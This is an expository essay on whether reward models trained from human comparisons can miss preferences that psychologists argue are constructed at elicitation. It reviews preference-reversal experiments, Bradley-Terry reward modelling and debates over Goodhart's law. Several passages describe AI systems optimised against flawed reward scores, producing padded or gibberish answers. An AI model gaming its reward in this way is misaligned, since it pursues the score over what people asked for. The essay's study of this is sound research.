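# Constructed preferences and reward models: can a proxy miss a preference that did not exist before it was elicited?

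## Preferences, ways of asking, and reward models

A preference is a person's ranking of one option over another. Nobody can observe this ranking directly, so researchers have to elicit it, which means getting the person to express it, for example by choosing between two things or naming a price. In experiments going back to the late 1960s, psychologists have found that the ranking people express often changes with how they are asked. Many psychologists have concluded that people frequently construct a preference while they answer rather than recall one they already had.

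Builders of AI systems pay people, known as annotators, to compare or rate a chatbot's outputs, and they train a second system, a reward model, to predict those judgements. They then train the chatbot to score well with the reward model, which serves as a proxy for what people want. Researchers often report that this proxy goes wrong, for instance by giving answers high scores just for being long. They assume that people want something and that the reward model got it wrong. If the annotators had no preference until someone asked them, it is not obvious what the reward model got wrong.

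### What choice theory assumes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as an agent's subjective evaluation of one item in comparison with another. This leaves open what kind of thing a preference is. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences through choices alone, without referring to mental states. Economists have largely not adopted this definition, and philosophers still argue over whether the preferences in economic theory are the mental states people ordinarily mean by the word or something more technical.

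Completeness, one of the standard theory's four assumptions about preferences, means that for any two options a person ranks one above the other or ranks them equal. Ranking two options equal is different from having no ranking of them, and real people have many gaps in their rankings. Some gaps would close in exactly one way if the person thought a little longer or learned a little more. Others could close in several ways, and nothing settles in advance which it will be. A few may never close. The encyclopedia's example is a person who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. A gap that could close in several ways looks a lot like what psychologists describe when they say that people make up a preference on the spot.

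Transitivity means that if a person ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, they rank A at least as high as C. The usual argument for it is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap she likes. She starts with A, pays to swap it for C, pays to swap C for B, and pays to swap B for A. She ends up with the stamp she started with and thirty cents less. The argument works only if she keeps paying no matter how the earlier trades went, which a sensible collector might not do. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) explains that transitivity also lets a theorist give every option a single number, its utility, so that people prefer whichever option has the higher number. An option's number does not depend on what else is on offer.

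The remaining two assumptions concern how people are asked for their preferences. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) distinguishes description invariance, which means that a preference does not depend on how the options are described, from procedure invariance, which means that it does not depend on how it is elicited. Tversky and Kahneman call invariance so basic that theorists tacitly assume it and rarely state it as an axiom to test.

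People do not satisfy it. Tversky and Kahneman describe a study in which respondents chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some read that 90 of 100 surgical patients live through the operation and its aftermath, and others read that 10 of 100 die. The two versions gave equivalent figures for both treatments and at every later date. Of the 247 people who read about survival, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of the 336 who read about deaths. The wording affected experienced physicians no less than patients. The study shows that wording greatly changed the group's choices, but because different people read each version, it can't show that any individual switched.

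*Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) explains procedure invariance by comparing it to weighing objects. To find the heavier of two objects, a person can put them on opposite sides of a pan balance, or weigh each one alone and compare the readings. Both methods should pick out the same object, because each object has a definite mass whichever instrument is used. Classical theory likewise assumes that a person's preference order exists before it is measured. Experiments on preference reversals, in which people choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other, are evidence against this assumption. Slovic concludes that without stability across descriptions and procedures, no utility scale can represent a person's preferences. If the methods disagree, Slovic asks, "how can preferences be defined and in what sense do they exist?"

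### How a reward model learns from comparisons

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a training method with two steps. Developers first train a reward model on pairwise judgements from many annotators, so that it can score any piece of text. They then optimise the language model against those scores. The method is appealing because most people can choose between two answers, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good one.

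Developers collect preferences in several formats, each with its own wording, response scale and set of options. According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on the method, annotators most commonly see two answers to the same prompt and compare them on a graded scale. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so forces a decision. Developers then typically discard the grades and keep only which answer won. In a different format, annotators rate one answer at a time, perhaps from 1 to 5, and developers can turn the ratings into pairs by matching the top-rated answer with a lower-rated one. In either case, "chosen" means only that an answer beat the one it was paired with, and both may be wrong.

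To get from these verdicts to scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each answer a number r, its reward, and sets the probability that A beats B at

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))

When the two rewards are equal, the probability is one half. If A's reward is higher by 1, A has about a 73% chance of being preferred, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. The reward model is usually a language model with an extra component that outputs one number for a prompt and an answer. In training, it scores both answers in a pair, the formula turns the gap into a probability, and the algorithm adjusts the model to make the annotators' verdicts more probable. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the preferred answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook,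 describes this as logistic regression on reward differences and notes that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a given prompt doesn't change the probabilities. A score is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

The same treatment states that the formula assumes a latent reward that already exists and that annotators' comparisons reveal only noisily. Suppose 60% of annotators pick A over B. The formula treats this as a small gap in latent reward, blurred by noise. It does not distinguish a hundred annotators who waver between the two from sixty who firmly favour A and forty who firmly favour B. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues that a reward model need not recover the size of the gaps, as long as it puts answers in the same order as the "true reward". This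 weaker requirement still assumes that a true reward exists.

A reward model's structure guarantees much of what classical choice theory assumes, whatever the annotators did. The model can score any answer, so it ranks every pair, which satisfies completeness. The scores are ordinary numbers, so the ranking cannot be circular. The model's input is a prompt and an answer, with no record of the format in which anyone judged them, so it outputs one score even if ratings and side-by-side choices disagree. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, describes the result as, at best, a compression of many dimensions into a single number. The structure does not guarantee description invariance, because a reward model can score two answers differently when they give the same information in different words. Developers may want this, since annotators are partly judging the wording.

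Optimisation then runs as a loop, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes. The AI system writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also add a penalty that grows as the system moves away from its starting point. They do this because the reward model learned from a limited sample of text, and optimising for high scores may lead the system to produce text unlike anything the annotators saw, where the scores are unreliable.

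### Goodhart's law and its target

The worry behind that penalty is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017) provides notation that many AI safety researchers use. V is the true goal, and U is the proxy being optimised, a measurable stand-in that has so far correlated with V. In an example from *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024), exam marks (U) normally track students' knowledge (V), but students under enough pressure to get good marks may cheat, which raises their marks without increasing their knowledge.

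*The reverse Goodhart problem* separates the law into two claims. The first, that maximising U raises V by less than maximising V itself would, is close to a tautology. The second is that under strong optimisation of U, V rises at first, then rises more slowly, and finally falls. This claim is substantive and can be false. Karwowski and colleagues measured how often it is true in small simulated worlds, mostly grids and random networks of states. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, built a series of proxies between the two, and trained agents on the proxies under increasing pressure. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, which is often enough for developers to worry about but too rare for them to assume it will happen.

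In those experiments, V is a list of numbers that the researchers drew themselves and can look up, so it clearly exists. With a reward model, U is the score, which is just as easy to find, but V is supposed to be what people prefer, and no one has a list of that. Formal work on Goodhart's law accommodates this. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, for example, allow that the intended goal may be unknown. If V exists but is unknown, the claim that U has diverged from V is still true or false, though hard to check, whereas if V does not exist, there is nothing for U to diverge from.

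RLHF researchers have noticed that the method requires V to exist. In their history of RLHF, Lambert and colleagues list "Human preferences and goals exist" as the first assumption. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, find that the training pipeline relies on the premise that each person has a preference for the annotation task to capture.

### The argument that there is nothing to miss

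Call it a miss when a proxy ranks outcomes differently from the standard by which someone judges it. The sceptical argument is then short.

1. A miss needs a target. Without a standard, no ranking can depart from it.
2. The target of a reward model is what people prefer.
3. For some pairs of outputs, people have no preference before someone asks. They construct one during the asking, and a different format would have led them to construct a different one.
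4. So for those pairs a reward model has nothing to miss except the answers to some format.

On this argument, a reward model can still be wrong about which response annotators will pick, and its developers can detect such errors by testing it on comparisons held out of training. The argument rules out the more serious charge that critics of reward models usually have in mind, that a model matched the annotators' choices perfectly and was still wrong about what they wanted.

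The argument depends mostly on the third premise, and more on its second half than its first. A reward model can miss a preference that did not exist until someone asked about it, just as a person can break a promise that did not exist until they made it. If asking produced the same preference whatever the format, and the preference then lasted, a reward model could still fail to match it the next day. The problem arises when each format produces its own ranking and there is no reason to favour one of them. The premise also covers only some pairs, since almost everyone already prefers, for example, a legible letter from their doctor to an illegible one.

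The second premise is also weaker than it looks. If someone judged a reward model by what is true, or by what is good for people, the target would still exist even if every preference were constructed during elicitation. Most descriptions of RLHF, though, give human preferences as the target.

### Three answers and two reward models

In a hypothetical case, a user asks a factual question and there are three candidate answers. Answer A is short and correct, B is long and polished, and C is gibberish.

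If 100 people see A and B side by side and 60 choose A, a reward model trained on these choices fits them best when it predicts a 0.6 probability of choosing A. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, exp(rA - rB) = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so A's reward is higher than B's by ln 1.5, or about 0.405.

Now suppose the same people rate each answer alone on a scale from 1 to 7, and B averages 5.4 while A averages 4.9. This could happen without anybody being inconsistent, since sixty people might like A slightly better while forty like B much better. But if many of the people who chose A over B also gave B the higher rating, then those individuals gave conflicting answers in the two formats.

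C loses to both A and B in every format, whether people compare the options side by side, rate each one alone, or put a price on it, and under every wording anyone has tried. If all 100 people reject C every time, the formula gives no finite gap between its score and theirs, and further training keeps pushing C's score down.

Two developers each build a reward model. The first model ranks B over A. Its developer could have produced that ranking by training on pairs made from the ratings, or by training on the side-by-side choices and ending up with a model that adds points for length. An AI system optimised against this model will write long, polished answers. The second model ranks C first, and a system optimised against it will produce gibberish. Has either model missed anything, and does it matter which data the first developer used?

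## The view that preferences are made when people are asked

The main evidence for the sceptical argument comes from psychologists who think that people often make up a preference on the spot. Slovic introduces their position with a passage in which Amos Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler compare three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them. He thinks each pitch is a ball or a strike whatever he says, and that he may get it wrong. The second calls them as they are and doesn't think he can get them wrong. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Similarly, people might already have a value and report it with some error, as they would their body temperature. They might know it directly, as they know the multiplication table. Or they might produce it when asked. Tversky and Thaler think the experiments fit the third umpire best.

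The psychologists accept that people have preferences after answering, just as this umpire accepts that a batter has a strike once he has called it. They deny only that the preference was always there before the question, and they don't say this about every preference. Slovic applies it to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes, surgical treatments and gambles.

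### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

In 1968 Slovic and the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein found that people relied mostly on the chances of winning and losing when they chose between gambles or rated how attractive they were, but mostly on the amounts of money when they put a price on a gamble. This suggested that someone could design two gambles so that a person would choose one but ask a higher price for the other.

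In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) designed pairs of this kind. In one pair, the "P bet" offers a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the "$ bet" offers a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average the two pay almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 students made a hypothetical choice between the bets in each pair, and about an hour later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They chose the P bet about half the time, but 127 students (73%) gave the $ bet the higher price in every pair where they had chosen the P bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 83% never made it.

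Indifference between the bets doesn't seem to explain why some students' preferences later reversed. The students marked how strongly they preferred the bet they chose, on a scale from 1 to 4, and the average was 2.94. Preferences that later reversed were as strong as those that didn't.

Another explanation is carelessness. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this with a simple model in which each person has one true preference and sometimes misreports it. Let p be the probability that someone truly prefers the P bet, and suppose that people make slips at one fixed rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Four results are possible for any pair. Let a be the share of cases in which the P bet wins both the choice and the pricing, and d the share in which the $ bet wins both. Let b be the share in which people choose the P bet and price the $ bet higher, and c the share in which they do the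 opposite. The slip rates then cancel out, leaving

p(1 - p) = (ad - bc) / ((a + d) - (b + c))

In the first experiment, a was 0.085, b was 0.425, c was 0.031 and d was 0.459, which makes p(1 - p) about 0.29. No probability satisfies this, because p(1 - p) is never more than 0.25. The closest fit is p = 0.5, at which random slips should produce the two kinds of reversal equally often, but one was almost fourteen times as common as the other. Random slips therefore can't be the whole explanation, though people could still have a true preference, with pricing systematically pushing their answers in one direction.

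In a third experiment, 14 students played for real money. They answered every question three times, and before the last round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and urged them to reconsider. Six students still reversed whenever they could, and five reversed some of the time. The experimenter then tried to talk these eleven out of it. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so only when the experimenter showed them how he could use them as a money pump. He would sell them the $ bet at their own high price, swap it for the P bet they preferred, buy that back at their own low price, and keep the difference. Two refused to change anything. One student said that the two different models he used for choosing and pricing were "sound enough" for betting and that he wouldn't change them.

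Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, moved the experiment to the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, where a professional dealer ran the game and players used their own money. Forty-four people, including seven dealers, completed 53 games. Each chip was worth between 5 and 25 cents, and the largest loss was $82.75. In the pricing task, a player named a selling price for a bet, and a roulette wheel then generated an offer. If the offer was at least as high as the price, the player sold the bet for the amount of the offer, and otherwise had to play it. This gave players a reason to be honest, because their price determined whether they sold the bet but not how much they received for it.

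In one pair of bets at the casino, the P bet offered an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24, while the $ bet offered a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both were worth nine chips on average. Across all the favourable pairs, players chose the P bet 229 times, and in 185 of those cases (81%) they priced the $ bet higher. When they chose the $ bet, they priced the P bet higher 10% of the time.

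The casino game also included unfavourable bets, made by swapping the wins and losses in the favourable ones. These helped to answer the objection that players asked too much for the $ bets simply because they liked to gamble or were bargaining. Such players would also have priced the unfavourable $ bets too high. Instead, with a large possible loss in view, players priced them too low. Of the 112 times they chose the unfavourable $ bet over the P bet, they then priced it below the P bet 85 times (76%).

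Economists had good reason to hope that the effect would go away, since it challenged transitivity and also suggested that people might not be maximising anything at all, as Grether and Plott (1979) saw in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*. Slovic recounts that they set out to "discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics" and listed thirteen possible objections, including that people might have behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They ran the experiments themselves, added incentives, let people say that they were indifferent, and controlled for task order and bargaining habits. To their surprise, the reversals persisted. When another economist, Robert Reilly, put the money at stake on the desk in front of each participant, the rate fell somewhat but stayed substantial. Economists eventually eliminated the reversals in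 markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

### Finding out which assumption fails

Someone who reverses is being inconsistent, but the reversal alone doesn't show whether their preferences are circular or whether choosing and pricing have produced different rankings. For example, a person might choose H, a gamble with a high probability of winning, over L, a gamble with a low probability, but price L at $7 and H at $4. If those prices are accurate, meaning that she would choose in line with them, she prefers H to L, values L the same as $7, prefers $7 to $4, and values $4 the same as H. Her preferences are then circular, which violates transitivity. If the prices are not accurate, her choices may be transitive, and the reversal violates procedure invariance because choosing and pricing rank the gambles differently.

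Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, found a way to tell these apart. They added a fixed sum of cash as a third option and asked people to choose between it and each gamble. They looked at the reversals in which the cash fell between the person's two prices. In the example, the cash might be $5. The woman has already chosen H over L, so her two new choices have four possible outcomes.

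| L or $5? | H or $5? | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| L | $5 | Her choices run in a circle: H over L, L over $5, $5 over H |
| $5 | $5 | She overpriced L: she asked $7 for it but would rather have $5 |
| L | H | She underpriced H: she asked $4 for it but would rather keep it than take $5 |
| $5 | H | She overpriced L and underpriced H |

In the first row, her choices agree with her prices, so the problem must be that her choices are intransitive. In the other rows, her choices are transitive, and at least one price conflicts with them.

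People reversed their preferences 40% to 50% of the time, the usual rate. Circular (intransitive) choices accounted for 10% of the reversals and failures of procedure invariance for the other 90%, with overpricing of L alone accounting for nearly two-thirds of all reversals. This result counts against explaining reversals by giving up transitivity, as some economists had hoped to do while keeping the idea that people maximise something. The split may vary, since later experiments with delayed payments also found substantial intransitivity.

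Slovic notes that "overpricing" describes only the direction in which the price departs from the choice. It doesn't mean that the choice is right and the price is wrong, and the experiment can't show which of the two, if either, is the person's true preference.

### Why choices and prices differ

Psychologists explain most of the gap with two mechanisms. One is scale compatibility, which means that people give a feature of an option more weight when it is in the same units as their answer. Prices and payoffs are both in dollars, but the chance of winning has to be translated, which takes effort and introduces error. Asking for dollars also draws attention to dollars. Lichtenstein and Slovic had suggested in 1971 that people start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards, but not far enough. Their results also differed considerably between selling and buying prices. In their first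 experiment, students' selling prices for the $ bets averaged $3.56 more than the bets were worth. In their second, different students said what they would pay to play. Their prices for the $ bets averaged 4 cents less than the bets were worth, and reversals were less common.

If compatibility is the cause, reversals should become less common when the prizes are not money. Slovic reports an experiment in which reversals fell from 41% with money to 24% with prizes such as a week's pass to every cinema in town or a dinner for two. The drop supports the explanation, but compatibility does not account for many of the reversals that remained. Compatibility should also cause reversals when no gambling is involved. When Tversky and colleagues offered people $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher immediate cash value on the later one.

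The prominence effect applies to a wider range of questions. People give the most important feature more weight when they choose between options than when they match them by adjusting one until it is as good as the other. In one experiment, 67% of people chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other people saw the same two programmes with one figure missing and filled in a value that made them equally attractive. Their answers imply which programme they would choose. For example, someone who filled in less than $55 million, the actual cost of the programme that saved more lives, would presumably not choose it at that price. Inferred this way, only 4% favoured the programme that saved more lives.

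The explanation is that when people choose, they can follow a simple rule of taking the option that is better on what matters most, which is easy to do and to defend. When they match, they have to work out how much money a life is worth, and the figure they reach doesn't fit that rule. Slovic also counts pricing and rating as kinds of matching, so the effect is relevant to any comparison between ratings and side-by-side choices.

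These mechanisms are the best argument for the constructed view. If people were reading off an existing ranking and making mistakes, the mistakes would have no particular reason to depend on whether the answer is in dollars. Lichtenstein and Slovic predicted which way people's preferences would reverse before running the experiments, using only the features of the gambles and the kind of answer they asked for. Tversky, in a report on his own research, also writes that the main observation calling for a constructive approach is perhaps that choices depend on how they are elicited.

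### Changing the wording or the list of amounts

Framing effects, in which people respond differently to equivalent descriptions, are further evidence. In the lung cancer study, the wording changed the group's choices, but different people read each version. In *Preference Reversals During Risk Elicitation*, Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues kept the wording the same and gave the same people two different sets of options.

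Each of their 240 participants made 126 choices between a gamble on £400 and a sure amount. Half could win the money and half could lose it. A 1% chance of winning £400 is worth £4 on average. One list of sure amounts for that gamble ran £1, £2.70, £7.30, £20 and so on up to £400, so five of the seven amounts were above £4. The other list rose in equal steps from 40p to £7.60, with £4 in the middle. The researchers estimated what a gamble was worth to someone as the midpoint between the highest sure amount that person turned down and the lowest they accepted. A value below the gamble's average payoff counted as avoiding risk.

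With the stretched list, people avoided risk in 31% of cases when they had a small chance of winning. With the balanced list, they avoided it in 87% of cases involving gains, whether the chance was small or large. Kusev and colleagues conclude that people construct their attitudes to risk as they answer.

Some of this shift could appear even if nobody's preferences moved. Someone who always values the 1% gamble at £3 would turn down £2.70 and accept £7.30 on the stretched list. The midpoint is £5, which is above £4, so she would count as seeking risk. On the balanced list she would turn down £2.80 and accept £4. The midpoint is £3.40, so she would count as avoiding risk. Her attitude to risk seems to reverse only because the stretched list has a wide gap around her value. The same thing can happen with a 25% chance of winning, but less easily at the probabilities in between, so it probably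 doesn't account for the whole effect. Still, it shows that a coarse measurement can make a stable preference look constructed.

### Building preferences instead of finding them

If people construct a preference while answering, whoever writes the question helps construct it. Economists faced this problem long before AI developers did, because they use surveys to estimate how much people would pay to protect a wetland or clean up the air. Slovic describes an experiment in which 41% of respondents chose cleaner air over a better computer and then put a higher cash value on the computer. A survey that asked only for prices would have found that people cared more about computers.

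Slovic, Lichtenstein and the decision researcher Robin Gregory concluded that survey designers should work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". They wanted surveys to take people through the things at stake one by one and then help them combine these into a judgement they could defend. The philosopher Douglas MacLean made a similar point about informed consent. If a patient's preference between treatments takes shape while the doctor explains them, the doctor has to help the patient form it, without dominating the patient, rather than just pass on the information.

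On this view, the developer of a reward model helps create the preferences it is trained to predict. The choice between side-by-side comparisons and ratings, the wording of the instructions and the number of points on the scale all help determine what annotators prefer. Critics can object that the developer asked carelessly and got careless preferences, but that objection is to how the developer produced the standard for judging the reward model, and it applies even if the model matches that standard perfectly.

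### Goodhart's law without true values

In *Reducing Goodhart*, a sequence of five posts on a forum for AI alignment research, Charlie Steiner tries to rewrite Goodhart's law for people who have no single V. Unlike the psychologists, he starts from the fact that a human being is a physical system with no list of values stored inside. To infer values from that system, someone has to decide which parts of the world count as the person, what to do when the person says different things at different times, and how to extend the results to situations the person has never faced. Different decisions lead to different inferred values. He suggests that even someone who knew the exact state of a person's brain could infer more than one set of values, with nothing to make one of them the true set.

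He uses the name "Absolute Goodhart" for the usual picture, in which a proxy U diverges from a person's true values V. In this picture, V is an extremely small target and missing it is bad, so teaching an AI system human values seems bound to fail.

He proposes replacing this with Relative Goodhart, in which there is no V and inferred values can only be compared with other inferred values. Suppose a developer trains one reward model on side-by-side choices and another on ratings, and the two rank most ordinary answers similarly. An AI system that optimises hard for the ratings model may write answers that score very well on that model and very badly on the other. This resembles the usual account of Goodhart's law, except that the proxy diverges from another proxy instead of from a true preference.

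Steiner wants to treat some inferred values as better than others. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last post, he writes that people have preferences about how an AI system should model them, which he calls meta-preferences. In his view, an AI system behaves badly if it models people in a way they would object to, settles disagreements between models of them in a way they dislike, or pushes the world into a state where it no longer makes sense to treat people as having preferences. Annotators could therefore object to a developer's use of their ratings even if the reward model predicts those ratings perfectly.

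But someone has to elicit the meta-preferences too. If people's ranking of two gambles depends on the format of the question, their ranking of two ways of modelling them might depend on it even more, because few people have ever thought about how they should be modelled. Steiner accepts that his account is self-referential and thinks this is fine, which it would be if meta-preferences were steadier than the preferences they are supposed to sort out. He gives no evidence that they are, and the experiments with gambles give some reason to doubt it.

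A commenter on that post understood Steiner's practical advice to be that developers should compare several models of a person's values and keep the AI system away from unfamiliar situations where the models conflict. But the commenter pointed out that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, particularly if people want AI systems to invent new technologies. The advice is easier to follow for a chatbot that answers ordinary questions.

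A reader of the opening post made a more basic objection. The reader argued that Goodhart's law works as an impossibility result, and that someone proving a thing impossible should grant the other side as much as they can. The law therefore assumes the most generous case, in which V, the true set of values, exists. If proxies go wrong even then, they will hardly do better when V doesn't exist, so a developer who learns that it doesn't has no reason to worry less about proxies.

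This is right about the warning, because an AI system that optimises hard for a flawed score is no safer when its users' preferences are unsettled. But the argument doesn't apply to every pair of answers. Without V, something else has to make the result wrong. Sometimes there is an obvious candidate, such as everyone hating the result. Where people's answers depend on the format, there may be nothing that makes it wrong, and then it isn't clear what it would mean for the problem to have become worse. The reader partly concedes this by adding that the difficulty might be different rather than worse.

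The same reader also objected that Steiner's reasons are about how hard it is to infer V. Having to decide what counts as the person, or how to resolve their inconsistencies, makes good values hard to find, but it doesn't show that there are none. Steiner replied that he was mainly arguing against the habit of assuming that people have a utility function and then judging an AI system by it. His arguments support this weaker claim better than the claim that people have no true values.

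### From varying answers to a missing preference

The psychologists face the same complaint. They conclude that in many cases people had no preference before the question, because their answers vary with its format. That variation alone shows only that the format has some influence on the answer. A preference the person already had may also influence it.

The reversals refute the claim that choices and prices both accurately reflect one ranking. People may have a ranking that their choices, their prices or both distort, or they may have no ranking at all. The experiment with the added cash can't distinguish between these possibilities, because it only compares choices with prices. Lichtenstein and Slovic once favoured distortion. In their report on the casino, they wrote that the strain of combining different kinds of information may lead a person to strategies that "do an injustice to his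 underlying system of values". This was a natural way to describe 81% of players reversing, and the casino results don't contradict it.

The interviews don't settle the matter either. Nine of the eleven students changed at least one answer under pressure. Anyone who believes in an underlying preference can say that the students noticed a mistake and corrected it. But telling people that their answers are irrational is also a new, and not very neutral, way of asking them, so the students may have constructed a new preference to suit the interview.

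The psychologists' conclusion also requires the premise that a prior ranking would explain nothing. If compatibility accounts for the prices and prominence accounts for the choices, there is no need to add a hidden ranking that neither answer matches. This is a reasonable argument, about as good as those scientists generally use to drop an entity from a theory. But it depends on the two mechanisms accounting for everything, and they don't. Both concern how much weight people give to each feature, and explanations based on them assume that people like winning more money and want fewer deaths on the road. The 1990 experiment even relies on this assumption, since it treats everyone as preferring $7 to $4. If people constructed these preferences from scratch for every question, it would be strange that they always came out the same way.

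The evidence is strongest for trade-offs. It is quite plausible that most people have no settled view about how much extra money makes up for a lower chance of getting it, and that they work out a different answer each time. It is much less plausible that they have no view about whether money is better than nothing. This fits the limits Slovic places on the view. The third premise of the sceptical argument is therefore plausible for some pairs of options but not proven for any.

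### What the view implies for A, B and C

Even if people construct every preference when asked, the reward model that ranks gibberish first has still missed their preference. People may have had no preference between A and C until they saw them, but they construct the same one however they are asked, so the model's ranking conflicts with every answer that anyone could use to test it.

A is short and correct while B is long and polished, so choosing between them involves a trade-off, and different formats tend to produce different preferences when there is a trade-off. The prominence effect suggests that if annotators think correctness matters most in a factual answer, they will give it more weight when they choose than when they rate. A will then do better in choices than in ratings, as it does in the example.

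Whether the model that ranks B over A has missed a preference therefore depends on its training data. If its developer trained it on the ratings, it matches the preference that the ratings produced, and there was no earlier preference to miss. If the developer trained it on the choices and it learned to add points for length, it has missed a preference, because it gets those choices wrong. Only the second version would be mistaken, even if both gave every answer the same score and led a chatbot to write the same long replies. This is odd, but a defender of the view can accept it, since the developer decided whether the model was supposed to match the ratings or the choices.

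A critic who dislikes the long replies can still object to the developer's decision to use ratings. An annotator who rates B without the short correct answer next to it may not notice that the extra length adds nothing.

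## The view that a stable preference lies beneath the answers

Many economists assume that people have a stable ranking which their answers distort, and the experiments with gambles don't rule this out. On this view, an annotator has a preference before anyone asks about it, and her answers measure it imperfectly. A reward model could then predict all her answers and still be wrong about what she prefers.

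### Stable value plus chance

The simplest version of this view explains why a person might choose differently on different occasions. In a random utility model, an option's value to her has a fixed part and a random part, and she picks whichever option has the higher total at that moment. The Bradley-Terry model is one example.

Theorists disagree about what the random part is. It could be variation in the person's mood and attention, or reasons she had that the researcher failed to record. Either way, they assume that the fixed part exists before the question is asked. But the same statistics would describe someone with no fixed values who makes up an answer each time and chooses A 60% of the time. A random utility model's good fit to the data is therefore not evidence that the fixed part exists.

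Differences in noise can also look like differences in taste. If A is worth 1 more than B to two annotators, the formula predicts that the first will choose A 73% of the time. If the second is three times as noisy, she will choose A only 58% of the time and seem to care less about the difference. *Formal Models of Informal Processes* (2012) warns that inexperienced consumers probably differ a lot in how noisy they are, so methods that ignore this will exaggerate how much people's tastes differ. It also discusses the compromise effect, in which an option becomes more popular when it is in the middle of the range on offer, and derives some models of it from the principles of rational choice under risk. Someone unsure of her own tastes might pick the middle option as a hedge, so her answer can change with the set of options even when she is choosing rationally.

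### Adding a bias for each format

Random slips can't explain why nearly all the reversals with gambles went the same way. Anyone who wants to keep the stable preference has to add a second kind of error, which depends on the format and pushes answers in a particular direction:

answer under format m = underlying value + bias of format m + noise

A bias distorts the comparison between A and B only if it favours one of them. A bias that raises every answer equally, like that of a generous rater, cancels out. If D is the underlying value of A minus that of B, and bias(m) is the amount by which format m favours A, then the researcher observes a gap of D + bias(m) + noise.

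Suppose the figures for A and B describe a single annotator, who answers each question many times and never remembers her earlier answers. When she sees A and B side by side, she picks A 60% of the time, which the formula converts to a gap of about 0.4 in A's favour. Her ratings average 4.9 for A and 5.4 for B, a gap of 0.5 in B's favour. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose one point on the rating scale equals one unit of reward.

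Asking her again removes the noise. If the gap between one pair of ratings has a random error of about 1 point, the average over 100 pairs has an error of about 0.1, and over 10,000 pairs about 0.01. But this average gets closer and closer to D + bias(rating), and the bias is the same however often she answers. With the noise gone, the researcher has two equations:

D + bias(choice) = 0.4

D + bias(rating) = -0.5

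Subtracting one from the other shows that the two biases differ by 0.9. Her answers don't show how large either bias is, so D could have any value.

| Assumption | D | Bias of choice | Bias of rating | What she really prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices are unbiased | 0.4 | 0 | -0.9 | A |
| Ratings are unbiased | -0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | B |
| The biases are equal and opposite | -0.05 | 0.45 | -0.45 | B, barely |
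| Both formats strongly favour B | 2 | -1.6 | -2.5 | A, by a lot |

A third format would add a third equation but also a third unknown bias. However many formats the researcher tries, there is one more unknown than there are equations, so solving for the preference requires an assumption about the biases.

### Borrowing the size of the bias

Health economists have tried to supply such an assumption. Suppose an interviewer asks a woman to compare living with chronic back pain with having an operation that will either restore her to full health or kill her. She says the two would be equally good if the operation had a 90% chance of success. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, weights the value of each outcome by its probability. If death is worth 0 and full health is worth 1, life with back pain must therefore be worth 0.9.

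Researchers can also reverse the question by fixing the chance of success at 90% and asking which guaranteed state of health would be equally good. The respondent should name something as bad as the back pain. Sugden (2022) explains in *Debiasing or regularisation* that people usually name something better.

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, propose a correction. They acknowledge that correcting a bias requires knowing more about its size or nature, and they take both from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people actually choose between risky options. In that theory, losses weigh more than equal gains. The first question, unlike the reverse question, makes the woman think of the back pain as what she already has, so that death is a loss.

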